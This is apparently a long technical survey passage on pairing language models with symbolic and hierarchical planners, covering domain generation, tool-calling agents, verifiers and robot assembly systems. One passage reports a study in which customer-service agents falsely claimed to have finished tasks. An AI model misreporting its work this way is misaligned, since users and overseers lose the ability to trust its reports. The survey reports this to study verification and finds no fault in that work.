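Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues wrote 24 new domains for *ALPSBench* to avoid testing language models on files they might have memorised. In eight of the domains, they added or removed facts in single actions and asked nine language models, of which GPT-5 mini was the newest, to diagnose the result. When asked whether an action contained an error, with two worked examples in the prompt, the models flagged 196 of 648 correct actions and missed 53 of 432 faulty ones. A builder who applied every suggested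 correction would therefore damage many correct actions.

Missing facts were harder to spot than added ones. Without worked examples, the language models recognised 83% of cases correctly when asked about an added fact and 70.5% when asked about a missing one. They named the missing fact in only 44.5% of cases. In a more open test, they had to decide whether there was an error, what kind it was and which fact caused it. The best model, o4-mini, answered 30 out of 40 correctly.

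The same weakness appeared when the language models wrote the operators themselves. GPT-5 mini did best on the 16 easier domains, where five of its domains passed the plan cross-check. On the eight hardest domains, the most common mismatch was a generated domain that accepted the reference plan but also produced a plan that the reference domain rejected. Missing preconditions are a typical cause, so the tests with unsolvable cases and invalid plans deserve as much effort as the tests with known deliveries.

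### What feedback helps

In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu compared three ways of generating a PDDL domain. The language model wrote the whole file at once, wrote one action at a time, or wrote each action's parameters, preconditions and effects in separate steps. They used about 100 domains and nine language models, and sent errors from a syntax checker back to the model for up to three rounds of correction.

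| Method | Files accepted at first attempt | Accepted after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file at once | 32% | 87% |
| One action at a time | 65% | 93% |
| Separate steps for each action | 61% | 93% |

Writing one action at a time took about 2.7 times as many language-model calls as writing the whole file at once. Splitting each action further took about 2.5 times as many calls again, with no clear gain.

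A checker that showed the faulty line, its line number and the expected type raised o3-mini's acceptance rate for whole files to 91%, compared with 84% in an earlier study that used a less detailed checker. Feedback of this kind fixes form better than meaning. When language models wrote one action at a time, the corrections reduced syntax errors from 175 to 43 and errors in declaring names from 105 to 10, but type and argument errors rose from 35 to 40. The correction prompts also left out the original domain description, which let some repairs drift away from it. Including the description in every correction prompt can prevent this.

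Asking another language model for a critique made the domains worse. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed the actions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written, the average F1 score for preconditions fell from 65.9 to 55.2. The reviewer suggested changes to 81% of the actions and often recommended removing necessary facts. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may review better, but testing a domain with a plan that should fail gives more reliable feedback than a model's critique.

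### Choosing between several candidates

A builder can generate several drafts and choose among them instead of correcting one. Huang and colleagues had up to 15 instances of a language model write every action in a domain, then combined the versions. Ten instances and five actions give 10⁵ possible domains. A separate neural network compared each action with its description in ordinary language and discarded poor matches. In one setting, this filtering reduced 31,483 combinations to 1,051 and raised the share for which a planner found a plan from 10.9% to 23.0%.

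The system then ranked the plans by how well their actions matched the descriptions. Four experts compared its top two plans with two from a language model planning alone and one from a reference domain. The system's plans had an average rank of 2.97 (lower is better), ahead of the language model's 3.62 but clearly behind the reference's 1.79.

Testing only whether a plan exists is a weak way to select candidate domains, because a missing precondition makes problems easier to solve. This test would favour the loose domains that were common in the ALPSBench results.

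Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher's results suggest how to combine the meaning of names with strict tests. They compared language models with a symbolic program that finds the smallest repair passing every test, using 12 competition domains with randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. The program's repairs often differed from the true corrections, with an average F1 of 0.49. The best language model, GLM 5.2, reached an F1 of 0.87 without seeing the tests, but its repairs passed only 82% of them on average, and 6% in one domain. When the prompt included the test plans, the best average pass rate rose to 92%, with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the best F1 fell to 0.82.

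The symbolic program ignores names and picks arbitrarily between equally small repairs, so it can choose the wrong one. Suppose load doesn't record that the parcel is in the truck, and a good delivery plan therefore fails at unload. Adding the missing effect to load would make the plan valid, but so would removing unload's condition that the parcel be in the truck. Each repair takes one edit, though the second would let a truck unload parcels it never carried. A language model can use the word "load" to choose the right repair. An invalid plan that unloads a parcel nobody has loaded would also show that the second repair is wrong.

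Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher propose letting a language model rank the repairs while a symbolic program guarantees that they pass the tests, but have not yet built such a system. They also warn that the competition domains may have been in the language models' training data. A builder can approximate the idea now by requesting several repairs, discarding any that fail a test, and giving the expert the rest with a plan on which they differ.

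## Using a task hierarchy to direct software agents and tool calls

The actions in a plan can also be calls to software. To send a parcel, a company might register it with a carrier, print a label with the tracking number and email the customer, using a different program for each step. A software agent can do this work using a language model that can call outside programs, known as tools. The agent also includes a harness, the ordinary code that runs each call and returns the reply. Usually the model picks one call, reads the reply and picks the next.

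A task hierarchy can direct a software agent's tool calls in two ways. An HTN planner can fix the whole sequence of calls, which ordinary code then runs. Alternatively, the language model can receive one subtask at a time from the hierarchy and choose the calls for it.

| | Planner fixes the calls | Hierarchy hands out subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The tool planner of Jacopin and colleagues | ProcLLM |
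| Who chooses each call | The planner, before anything runs | The language model, during the run |
| Language-model calls | Two per request | One per action, and a second when that action is a check |
| What an expert can review beforehand | Every call and its place in the order | The subtasks and their stated effects |
| After an unexpected reply | The plan continues or stops | The language model can try something else |

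### Fixing the calls in advance

The system that Jacopin and colleagues built uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which programs offer tools to language models. Each program that offers tools is called a server. A server cannot call another server's tools, so something outside them has to carry the tracking number from the carrier to the printer. In most agents the language model does this. Here, the work has three layers:

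1. **Planning.** GTPyhop, a Python-based planner like Pyhop, produces the sequence of actions without contacting any server. The tracking number doesn't exist yet, so the plan contains a placeholder for it.
2. **Binding.** A configuration file assigns each action to one tool on one server. It also gives the position in the reply of each value that later steps need.
3. **Execution.** A program works through the plan, calls each tool, saves the listed values and inserts them into later calls.

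For the parcel, the plan and its binding might look like this:

```
PLAN                                  BINDING
register(pkg)                         carrier server, create_shipment
                                      save tracking = shipments[0].id
print_label(pkg, tracking_for_pkg)    printer server, print_label
                                      number = ${context.tracking}
email(pkg, tracking_for_pkg)          mail server, send_message
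                                      text = ${context.tracking}
```

print_label requires a tracking number and only register supplies one, so the planner can check that registration comes before printing, but it can't check the number itself. Since the methods don't refer to servers, the company could change carriers by editing the binding, without changing the method library.

The planned version saves the language-model calls mentioned earlier because the model doesn't have to process each tool's reply. An agent that chooses each step needs one call to pick the first tool and another after every reply, so N steps take N + 1 calls. The planned version needs one call to start the planner and one to start the execution. This comparison slightly favours the planner, because the agent's total includes a call to read the last reply, and the planned version would need a third call to do the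 same. The comparison also leaves out any calls that helped to write the domain model, for example with htn-creator.

Jacopin and colleagues name two other designs that avoid the repeated calls, ReWOO and LLMCompiler. Both have a language model write the whole list of tool calls at the start, without an HTN planner. Their own system instead takes the plan from a method library, and its planner always returns the same plan for the same input.

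### Tests on live databases and a simulated laboratory

The main demonstration applies the drug-target search mentioned earlier to breast cancer. The plan finds the disease's identifier and a gene linked to the disease. It then looks up the protein, the biological pathways, known and predicted protein structures, chemical compounds and published articles. It uses only eight of the 140 available tools and every server except the one for the pathway database KEGG, so seven of the eight.

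All eight steps succeeded in each of the three runs, which took 35, 29 and 15 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the databases. This is good evidence that the binding and execution layers work with real servers, but weak evidence of reproducibility, because all three runs replayed one stored plan, which the researchers started from a web page without a language model. A stricter test would be to word the same request in several ways and compare the plans, since in normal use the language model still chooses the domain and supplies the initial state.

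A second test concerned laboratory robots that prepare samples for PCR, a method of copying DNA. A plan for n samples has 31 + 6n + 2(⌈n/40⌉ − 1) actions, which gives 55 for four samples and 611 for a full plate of 96. Every plan completed at about 16.5 actions per second, so the longest took roughly 37 seconds. The three servers were simulations, so the test shows that the software can execute long plans, but not how often a real robot would make physical errors such as dropping a tube.

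Neither test included an ordinary agent for comparison, so neither measures how much time or money the planner saves or how many errors it prevents. The closest measurements come from *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They studied agents that follow written procedures without an HTN planner, and asked whether a language model could turn a procedure into programs before anyone had run it.

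On 84 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, these programs failed visibly on 32 and returned a wrong answer without an error on ten others. Writing and running them used 1.24 times as many tokens per task as following the procedure directly. The main cause was wrong guesses about values known only at run time. Ni and colleagues then let the agent complete each task once and wrote the programs from a record of that run. Repeating the task with the new programs used 81% fewer tokens with Sonnet 4.6 and 74% fewer with Claude Opus 4.8, with scores comparable to the direct runs. For an HTN builder, this suggests calling every tool at least once and writing its binding from the real replies.

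### When a tool returns something unexpected

If the carrier doesn't recognise the address and replies with a list of suggestions instead of a shipment, the binding finds no tracking number to save, so the label and the email will lack one. A misleading reply is more dangerous. In the drug-target plan, the binding takes the identifier of the first disease in the search results. If that is a related but different disease, the other seven steps can all succeed and return data about the wrong disease.

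The system streams errors to the web page but never replans in response. The planner also can't choose different methods for different replies, because it has only a placeholder for each reply during planning. An earlier system for web services, built on SHOP2, could call information services during planning. Jacopin and colleagues decided against this so that an expert could inspect the complete plan before any server received a request.

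Builders can add more protection by checking the result of each call. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives every tool a read-only check with three possible results: the intended effect holds, it doesn't hold, or the state is unclear. The third is needed because some systems take a while to show a change. If the carrier's reply gets lost, for example, the program can look for an existing shipment before it registers the parcel again. A check that omits a condition can accept a half-finished step, and one that is too strict can trigger needless retries.

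The program can also hand the failed step back to a language model. In Ni and colleagues' system, ordinary code runs the programs one after another. If a program fails twice, the language model receives that step with the error message, and the rest of the plan continues. This adds model calls only where a step fails, but the repair is not part of the plan the expert approved, so the system's behaviour is no longer bounded.

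Another option is to plan again from the new situation. Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, describe a travel-booking system between the two designs. A classical planner decides the order of the bookings, and a language-model agent makes each one. The agent may know things that the planner's domain model leaves out, such as the budget, and may therefore book a different flight from the one in the plan. A monitoring program compares each booking with the plan and responds according to the type of failure:

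| What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent booked nothing | Try the same step again |
| The agent booked something other than the planned item | Record the actual booking as a fact and plan the remaining steps again |
| The booking clashes with another in time | Remove the latest booking and plan again |

The demonstration covers one kind of task and includes no success rates. Another language model translates each booking into facts for the planner, so a translation error would affect every later plan. The system also can't yet handle cases where no available option fits the budget. An HTN planner could use the same scheme, and if it stored its task tree, it could keep the finished branches and replace only the failed subtask.

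### One subtask at a time

ProcLLM, the system by Hsiao and colleagues, leaves the choice of actions to the language model. Its agent works in a folder of text files that includes the request, the rules of the problem, a notes file and an answer file. Some problems also have a Python file, which the system runs whenever the agent changes it. The agent can read, write to or append to a file, or ask for a check of its current task. Each prompt contains the notes, the last ten commands and only the output of the latest command, so the agent loses anything it reads but doesn't write down.

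The hierarchy is written in ordinary language. For a trip, the task "process user request" splits into taking notes on the request, choosing a departing flight, choosing a returning flight and choosing a hotel. Each task has a stated effect and a list of the files that should show it. In outline, ProcLLM works like this:

```
tasks = [process user request]
split the first task for as long as a method matches it
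repeat up to 100 times, while tasks remain:
    show the language model the first task and its effect
    if it asks for a check:
        ask the verifier whether the effect holds
        if yes: remove the task and split the next one
        if no:  show the verifier's feedback in the next prompt
    otherwise: carry out its read, write or append
```

A compound task stays on the list behind its subtasks, so the agent returns to it after finishing them. On the travel problems, the subtasks produce only notes, and the agent writes the answer file when it returns to "process user request". Followed literally, the printed algorithm would split the task again at that point. The code in the paper's 2025 preprint keeps a record of finished tasks, presumably to prevent this.

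ProcLLM uses the vocabulary of HTN planning but works very differently from an HTN planner. Its methods have no preconditions, and the program takes the first method that matches and never backtracks. It also doesn't simulate actions before the agent carries them out, so there is no plan to verify and the soundness proofs from earlier sections don't apply. Hsiao and colleagues conclude that a task hierarchy does not replace a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can do.

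Their argument for the design rests on probabilities. Splitting a task into subtasks κ₀, …, κₙ₋₁ helps if

P(whole task) < P(κ₀) × P(κ₁) × … × P(κₙ₋₁).

If an agent completes each of four independent subtasks 90% of the time, it completes all four about 66% of the time, so splitting helps only if the agent would complete the undivided job less often than that. The researchers expect each subtask to succeed more often because the prompt concentrates on one small job. They also assume that the subtasks are independent, which is doubtful in travel planning, since an expensive flight can leave too little money for any hotel.

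### Deciding when a subtask is finished

When ProcLLM's agent requests a check, the system sends a language model the task's stated effect and the contents of the listed files, with instructions to break the effect into criteria and compare each with the files. A short program then searches the reply for "PASS: TRUE" and moves on to the next task if it finds it.

ChatHTN's verifier tasks do a similar job but give a much stronger result. They look up facts in the state the planner has computed, so they are always correct according to the domain model. ProcLLM's verifier has to judge whether a statement is true, for example that the notes contain the number and cost of a flight that suits the request. It can get this wrong, and it may give a different answer the next time.

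The verifier may also lack the evidence it needs. To check the departing flight, it receives the notes, the problem rules and the request, but not the flight database, so it couldn't tell a made-up flight number with a plausible price from a real one. The agent also writes the notes. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recommends basing the decision on a check that the worker can't write to, which here would mean looking up the flight.

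An imperfect verifier can still be useful. Suppose the agent gets a subtask right 80% of the time, and the verifier accepts 95% of correct results and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 76 correct results and four wrong ones. If the agent retries until a result is accepted, that result is correct 95% of the time. Four subtasks would then all be correct about 81% of the time, compared with 41% without a verifier. With 20 subtasks, the chance that all are correct drops to 36%, because each additional subtask could have a wrong result that the verifier accepts.

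Measurements from other agent systems suggest that ordinary programs check agents' work more reliably than language models do. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge 120 attempts at tasks in desktop software. Programs that inspected the software's state agreed with the human verdict on 113 attempts, while a language model using screenshots agreed on 95. The model missed small errors, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two.

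Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that claimed to have finished a job when the database showed otherwise. These false claims made up nearly half of all failures in the airline and retail tests. None of the five language models used as judges scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Confident wording misled them, and giving them the full task specification didn't help. ProcLLM's verifier could make similar mistakes, but the study doesn't show how often, because its judges were models from 2024 and 2025 that read transcripts, whereas ProcLLM's verifier reads files.

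Checking programs also make mistakes. In 450 trial runs, Wei and colleagues found 76 cases in which their own checker was wrong, and automatic repair fixed 68 of them. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a test for software agents. On 27 of them, the official checking program accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. One program searched the text of an analysis script for certain patterns, and a single line of code that never runs was enough to satisfy it. As *VReAct* (2026) points out, a fixed program's verdict is consistent but not necessarily correct.

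A builder can divide each stated effect into a part that a program can test and a part that needs judgement.

| Subtask | A program can check | Someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a flight | The flight exists for those cities and that date, and its price is within the budget | Whether it suits preferences such as "not too early" |
| Register a parcel | The carrier's records contain one shipment to that address | Whether the customer meant that address |
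| Take notes on a request | The cities and dates match the request | Whether the notes leave out anything important |

### ProcLLM on four benchmarks

Hsiao and colleagues compared agents given a human-written hierarchy with agents given the whole job as one task. Each agent had 100 steps. Simulators and test programs written by people scored the final answers, so a lenient verifier couldn't inflate the results.

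The first benchmark is a reduced version of TravelPlanner, with 43 requests for trips to a single destination. The agent has to book a departing flight, a returning flight and a hotel. The scores are cumulative, so the last row counts only the trips where all three were right.

| Correct up to and including | Nemotron 70b, no hierarchy | Nemotron 70b, hierarchy | gpt-oss-120b, no hierarchy | gpt-oss-120b, hierarchy |
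|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departing flight | 0.023 | 0.535 | 0 | 0.814 |
| Returning flight | 0 | 0.419 | 0 | 0.605 |
| Hotel | 0 | 0.116 | 0 | 0.395 |

The improvement is large, but even the best configuration completed only 17 of the 43 trips.

In the second benchmark, the agent must find a dish it can make from a list of ingredients, and it has two functions for searching a recipe database. On 20 problems, the hierarchy raised the success rate of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, from 0% to 25%. The success rate of a version of Nemotron 70b adapted for coding rose from 50% to 80%.

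The third is Blocks World, with three to nine blocks. Success generally fell as the problems grew, but gpt-oss-120b stayed at about 70% with a human-written hierarchy, compared with below 5% without one. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b with a hierarchy also did significantly better than gpt-oss-120b without one.

In the fourth benchmark, the agent moves groups of military units across a map until they surround a target. The hierarchy helped here too, and in one setting gpt-oss-20b with a hierarchy again outperformed gpt-oss-120b without one.

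The hierarchy made each step slower but usually reduced the number of steps, so total running time did not rise significantly. In the recipe benchmark, gpt-oss-120b was faster without a hierarchy because it answered immediately, apparently without searching the database, and its answers were always wrong.

### How much of the gap comes from rereading files

Without a hierarchy, gpt-oss-120b sometimes alternated between reading the request and the problem rules until it ran out of steps. It saw only the latest output, so each time it opened one file it lost the contents of the other. Nemotron and some other language models avoided this by taking notes, even without a subtask for it.

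All four human-written hierarchies include subtasks for taking notes, and the agent can't get past these until the verifier has found the information in the notes file. Part of the gap may therefore come from this requirement and not from dividing up the work. The standard prompt already told the agent to take notes after reading, so that instruction alone was evidently not enough. Hsiao and colleagues write that adding notes to the stated goal can ease the problem in domains such as Blocks World. An agent with this change would have been the fairest baseline, but they give no success rate for one.

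Rereading can't explain the whole gap. Nemotron doesn't habitually reread, yet it found the right departing flight for 23 of the 43 trips with a hierarchy and for only one without. On the recipe problems, gpt-oss-120b failed without looping. The Blocks World comparison is harder to interpret, because the agent that scored below 5% there used the language model that looped.

A harness can also interrupt loops without a task hierarchy. The harness in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) checks the command history for fixed patterns, such as rereading the same material without making an edit, and then tells the language model to try something different. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a simpler detector that looks for identical calls in a row. This detector would miss ProcLLM's loops, because the agent alternated between two files.

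The figure of under 5% is also a poor guide to how other agents perform in Blocks World without a hierarchy. In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent based on OpenAI's o3 solved 60% to 80% of the solvable problems. Results vary widely with the language model and the test. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports an average of 30% on solvable Blocks World tasks in the easier of its two settings, and 62.5% for the best configuration. A company that tests its own hierarchy should compare it with an agent that has a loop detector and keeps its full history, or at least reliable notes.

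### Hierarchies written by a language model

For Blocks World and the unit-movement game, Hsiao and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the hierarchy. Its prompt contained the problem rules, a description of the agent and its actions, and two sample tasks. Agents with these hierarchies did better than agents without one, but the results were mixed compared with the human-written versions. The researchers found that the generated hierarchies were generally less specific.

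The Blocks World versions show what "less specific" can mean. The human-written hierarchy has the agent plan how to unstack every block, after which it only has to build the required tower from loose blocks. Gemini's hierarchy has the agent plan how to clear only the misplaced blocks. This plan can be shorter, but the agent first has to work out which blocks are misplaced, which is much of the difficulty. In the unit-movement game, the human-written hierarchy divides the units into three groups and has the agent plan the moves for each group in turn. Gemini's version has a single subtask, "plan strategy", which leaves the agent to find a strategy by itself.

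The human authors had therefore put part of the solution into the hierarchy. That is a legitimate use of expert knowledge, but it means the scores depend on the quality of the advice as well as the benefit of smaller tasks. The experiments don't separate these effects, and one way to do so would be to give an agent the same advice in a single prompt, without the subtasks. Gemini also wrote only one hierarchy for each domain, so the mixed results could partly reflect a lucky or unlucky draft.

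## Building hybrids for robots and manufacturing

A failed tool call usually returns an error message, but a robot arm following a valid plan may instead stop halfway, knock something over or close its gripper on nothing. The planner's state records that a parcel is on a shelf, but not whether the arm can grip it. A hybrid for robots therefore needs to check whether the robot can carry out the plan before it moves, and return the result to the planner.

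### From a request to a movement

Suppose the parcel company installs a robot arm that moves parcels from a shelf to a conveyor belt, and a clerk types "send the books". The system needs seven parts to turn the request into a movement.

| Part | Job | Result for "send the books" |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Translate the request | The initial task toBelt(books) |
| Hierarchical domain model | Supply tasks, methods and operators | A method that splits toBelt into pick and place |
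| Symbolic planner | Find a sequence of actions | pick(books), place(books, belt) |
| Geometric check | Look for a grasp and a path without collisions | A path for the arm, or a reason why the search failed |
| Controller | Move the joints along the path | A stream of motor commands |
| Sensing | Measure what is where, before and after each step | The position of the books, from a camera |
| Replanning | Change the plan when the measurements and the planner's state disagree | A new plan, or a call to the clerk |

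Task and motion planning combines symbolic planning with geometric checks. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez had already made it hierarchical in 2011. The planner in their paper, *Hierarchical Task and Motion Planning in the Now*, commits to choices from the top down so that each plan stays short.

A builder also has to decide how far down the table the language model's influence reaches. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) restricts the language model to tool calls in a fixed format, which name objects and set a few bounded options. Other software computes every position, joint angle and path. The language model can still name the wrong parcel, but it can't specify a path that would drive the arm into the shelf.

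### When the arm can't reach the parcel

Suppose the books stand behind the vase. The planner returns pick(books) and place(books, belt), and a plan validator accepts both actions. But the motion planner, which searches for a path for the arm, fails because every path to the books hits the vase.

If the motion planner's only reply is "failed", the symbolic planner's state stays the same, so it may return the same two actions again. The reply has to become a fact that some precondition tests:

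```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?p - package)
  :precondition (and (on-shelf ?p) (hand-empty) (path-clear ?p))
  :effect (and (holding ?p)
               (not (on-shelf ?p)) (not (hand-empty))))
```

At the start, a program marks every path as clear, because testing each parcel in advance would take time. After the failed search, it deletes path-clear(books) and adds blocks(vase, books). The library then needs a method for each situation:

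| Method for toBelt(p) | Condition | Subtasks, in order |
|---|---|---|
| direct | path-clear(p) | pick(p), place(p, belt) |
| clear-first | blocks(q, p) | move-aside(q, p), toBelt(p) |

The action move-aside(q, p) puts q on a free part of the shelf, deletes blocks(q, p) and adds path-clear(p). The new plan is move-aside(vase, books), pick(books), place(books, belt). The geometric check runs again on each action because there may be no free space for the vase, or a second parcel may block the books.

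If the books are too far back for the arm, moving the vase won't help, so the program should record out-of-reach(books) instead, and the planner should report failure unless the library has a method for asking a clerk. A search may also fail only because the motion planner ran out of time, so it is worth retrying with a higher limit before recording anything. The program also has to discard these facts when someone rearranges the shelf.

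Some systems return the reason a plan failed to a language model instead of a planner. In *Bridging Semantics and Physical Execution* (2026), a language model drafts the steps for joining pairs of parts, and a program checks the draft. If the draft fails, the program adds the rejected plan, the failure messages and some guidance to the prompt for the next attempt. This needs no new predicates, but a language model can overlook a line in its prompt, whereas a planner can't use an action whose precondition is false.

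### How LODGE learns operators from a simulator

In the shelf example, someone had to foresee that paths could be blocked. Kienle, Arenz and colleagues (2025), in *LODGE*, try to discover missing conditions automatically. LODGE receives a request, a list of the robot's skills (ready-made movements such as closing the gripper) and a list of facts that a simulator can test. It then works as follows:

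1. A language model writes a PDDL domain with a few high-level actions, such as "screw in the bulb", and a goal.
2. The language model proposes a plan, and the system checks it against that domain.
3. For each action, the language model names the skills that would carry it out. If one skill is enough, the action needs no further splitting. Otherwise the action becomes a smaller planning problem, whose goal is the set of facts that the action should change. The language model writes lower-level actions for this problem.
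4. The simulator runs each skill. LODGE tests the action's preconditions beforehand and compares the resulting changes with its stated effects.
5. If they differ, a separate language-model call, the "error reasoner", reads the earlier exchanges and the simulator's report. It blames either an action's definition or the choice of skill. LODGE returns to the level where the error arose and tries again, up to 20 times per task.

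This is hierarchical planning, but not HTN planning. LODGE has no library of alternative methods. Its high-level actions are closer to ChatHTN's annotated tasks.

LODGE's check is stricter than a verifier task because it also looks for changes missing from the stated effects. Suppose the only stated effect of pick-up(cup) is that the robot holds the cup, but its lower-level steps also close the gripper and open a drawer. Kienle and colleagues call the closed gripper an overshoot, because it concerns what the action itself handles, and the open drawer a side effect, because the drawer is not one of the action's parameters. If the next high-level action requires an open gripper, the plan looks valid at the top level but fails at a lower level.

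When LODGE finds such a change, it has the language model add it to the high-level action's effects. Side effects are harder to add than overshoots because the action needs a new parameter for the extra object. The smaller GPT-4o mini struggled with this. Detecting a side effect doesn't prevent it. If a flight plan unloads another customer's parcel, LODGE could record that in the action's effects, but the planner would avoid unloading the parcel only if the goal or a later action needed it on the plane.

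### LODGE's results

The tests of LODGE covered 21 logistics tasks and 24 household tasks, such as heating food in a pan. The plans averaged 23 skills. All the systems below used GPT-4.1 mini.

| System | Logistics, solved of 21 | Household, solved of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 1 | 3 |
| Language model with simulator feedback | 17 | 13 |
| Domain written by a language model, then a classical planner | 0 | 0 |
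| LODGE | 20 | 13 |

Most of the improvement comes from the simulator's feedback. With the same feedback and no domain model, the language model solved almost as many tasks as LODGE. But LODGE produces a domain model that later tasks can reuse, and its logistics plans were four skills shorter on the tasks both solved. In a separate test, keeping the domain model between logistics tasks cut the input from 54,000 to 31,000 tokens per successful task.

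The zeros in the third row come from a method that relies on people to correct the language model's draft. The researchers skipped that step to compare automatic systems, and the uncorrected drafts were of little use. Many had two predicates for one property, such as appliance-on and appliance-off, and actions that changed only one of them.

In a further test, LODGE received plans from a classical planner as suggestions. With no domain description in the prompt, GPT-4.1 mini then solved 15 of the logistics tasks instead of 20. The best logistics result therefore came from a configuration in which a language model, not a symbolic planner, chose the plan. The researchers note that a classical planner can exploit flaws in a generated domain, for example by taking a shortcut that a missing precondition allows.

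The 2025 version of LODGE could test only the predicates it received at the start. If the language model invented a predicate such as aligned(bulb, base), the simulator could not check whether it was true. In a 2026 follow-up by Kienle, Alt and colleagues, *Learning Hierarchical Domain Models through Environment Interaction*, the language model also writes a short Python program for each invented predicate, which uses the positions of the objects to decide whether the predicate holds. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, labels recorded examples, and the system adjusts or rewrites any program whose results differ too often from the labels. A classical planner now produces the plans.

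The 2025 paper demonstrated a lamp assembly from FurnitureBench, a set of robot manipulation tasks, but gave no success rate. The follow-up adds tables, a stool and a desk, and measures success on all the furniture. For these tasks, the system started with a single predicate, assembled(x, y), and had to invent the other predicates. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over three runs. The second column shows the draft-only method from the previous table, and the third shows a method that generates several domains and compares them by acting in the environment.

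| Domain | Draft only | Several candidates | LODGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Household | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Lamp | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Round table | 0.15 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Square table | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Stool and desk | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

The round table reused the domain model from the lamp, and the stool and desk reused the one from the square table. Reuse helped when the first model was good, but it evidently carried over the weaknesses of a poor one. The lamp figure is also hard to interpret because, according to the text, LODGE assembled the lamp in two of three runs. These results are encouraging for a system that receives no human corrections, but it is not yet ready for a furniture factory. The method assumes that a skill always has the same result and that the robot can observe everything, and neither is true on a shop floor.

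*HiTAMP* (Kienle, Alt and colleagues, 2025) describes one such correction in detail. HiTAMP has nearly the same design as the first LODGE, and its only reported experiment is a simulated lamp assembly. The language model split "screw in the bulb" into moving above the base, inserting the bulb and turning it. The insertion failed because no step had aligned the bulb with the base. HiTAMP replanned only that branch, adding an align step, and the insertion and screwing then succeeded. The paper gives no success rate, and tests on a physical robot were still to come.

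### TAPAS and requests that don't fit the domain

TAPAS, from *Adaptive Domain Modeling with Language Models* (Babu, Schillinger and Asfour, 2025), addresses a different problem, in which the domain model cannot express what the user wants. For example, a user might ask for a tower with the largest block at the bottom when the domain doesn't include block sizes. TAPAS divides the work among three language-model agents, which write the domain, the initial state and the goal respectively. The later agents can call tools to request a new predicate, a changed action or a missing object from the earlier ones.

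For the tower, the goal agent requests a size for each block. The domain agent adds it and gives the stacking action the precondition size(b1) < size(b2), where b1 is the block that goes on top. The initial-state agent asks the user for any missing sizes. A symbolic planner then solves the problem.

In tests with GPT-4o on seven standard domains of 20 problems each, TAPAS solved 88% of the problems on average. It averaged almost 99% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 19% with GPT-4o mini, so the result depends heavily on the language model. These figures don't cover domain generation, because the tests used domains that TAPAS had already generated successfully. The tests of requests that needed a new property used four sets of five problems.

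| New requirement | Domain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Colour in the goal | Stacking blocks | 100% |
| Size in the goal and the stacking action | Stacking blocks | 90% |
| Battery level in the goal and the actions | Robots carrying objects | 100% |
| Battery level in the goal and the actions | Robots painting floor tiles | 70% |

Most failures in the last row occurred because the agent assumed a starting battery level instead of asking the user. On a real robot, the plan would look valid until the battery ran out.

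Agents that edit operators can also weaken a safety rule. To limit this risk, a person should approve any edit that removes a precondition or changes an effect, because it can admit plans that the old domain rejected. A program could accept added preconditions automatically, since they can only rule out plans.

TAPAS has a symbolic planner but no task hierarchy, and Babu and colleagues list adding one as future work. Its guarantee covers the plan but not the robot's execution of it. Because the generated actions may not match the robot's skills, a language model rewrites the plan in ordinary English, and another language-model agent picks a skill for each sentence. In a simulated household, the agent achieved both of its goals, placing a pie on a table and heating and serving salmon. It received the state directly from the simulator, so the test did not cover errors in perception. A language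 model checks the outcome and can suggest another way to carry out the steps, but the system doesn't yet return to the planner when execution fails.

### Hybrids for assembly work

The closest match to a full HTN hybrid for a factory is *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Vision-Language-Action Deployment in Industrial Assembly* (2026). A language model writes an HTN from an instruction and the product and process specifications. A symbolic planner checks that each step's requirements are met and that the sequence respects spatial and operational limits. A program then compiles the sequence into a behaviour tree, which repeatedly tests conditions while the robot works and selects the next action. The tree directs a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Human workers do the steps that need great dexterity.

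As in the earlier sections, the language model writes and a symbolic program checks. But if the language model also turns the specifications into the planner's limits, the check is not independent of the model. The abstract mentions an evaluation with physical and logical criteria but gives no task count or success rate, so the paper is better evidence for the design than for its performance.

HTN planners without a language model are further along than hybrids in some respects. *Hierarchical Task Planning for Human-Robot Collaborative Assembly* (Pegoraro, Giacomuzzo et al., 2025) describes E-UHTP, which plans for a robot and a worker who don't communicate with each other. It handles joint actions, recovers from failures and replans during the work. It builds its task network from hand-annotated videos of people doing the assembly. In several simulated assembly scenarios, it outperformed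 the planners it was compared with. A company that already has annotated videos should consider this route before adding a language model, which would mainly save the work of annotating.

### Systems called hierarchical that have no planner

"Hierarchical" in a paper's title often means only that one language-model prompt passes work to another, as in *Hierarchical Prompting with Dual LLM Modules for Robotic Task and Motion Planning* (Źróbek, Pulli and colleagues, 2026). One prompt is used to choose an object to pick up and where to put it, and the other to convert a phrase such as "to the left of the plate" into coordinates. The system has no operators, methods or symbolic planner, so nothing checks a plan before the robot starts carrying it out.

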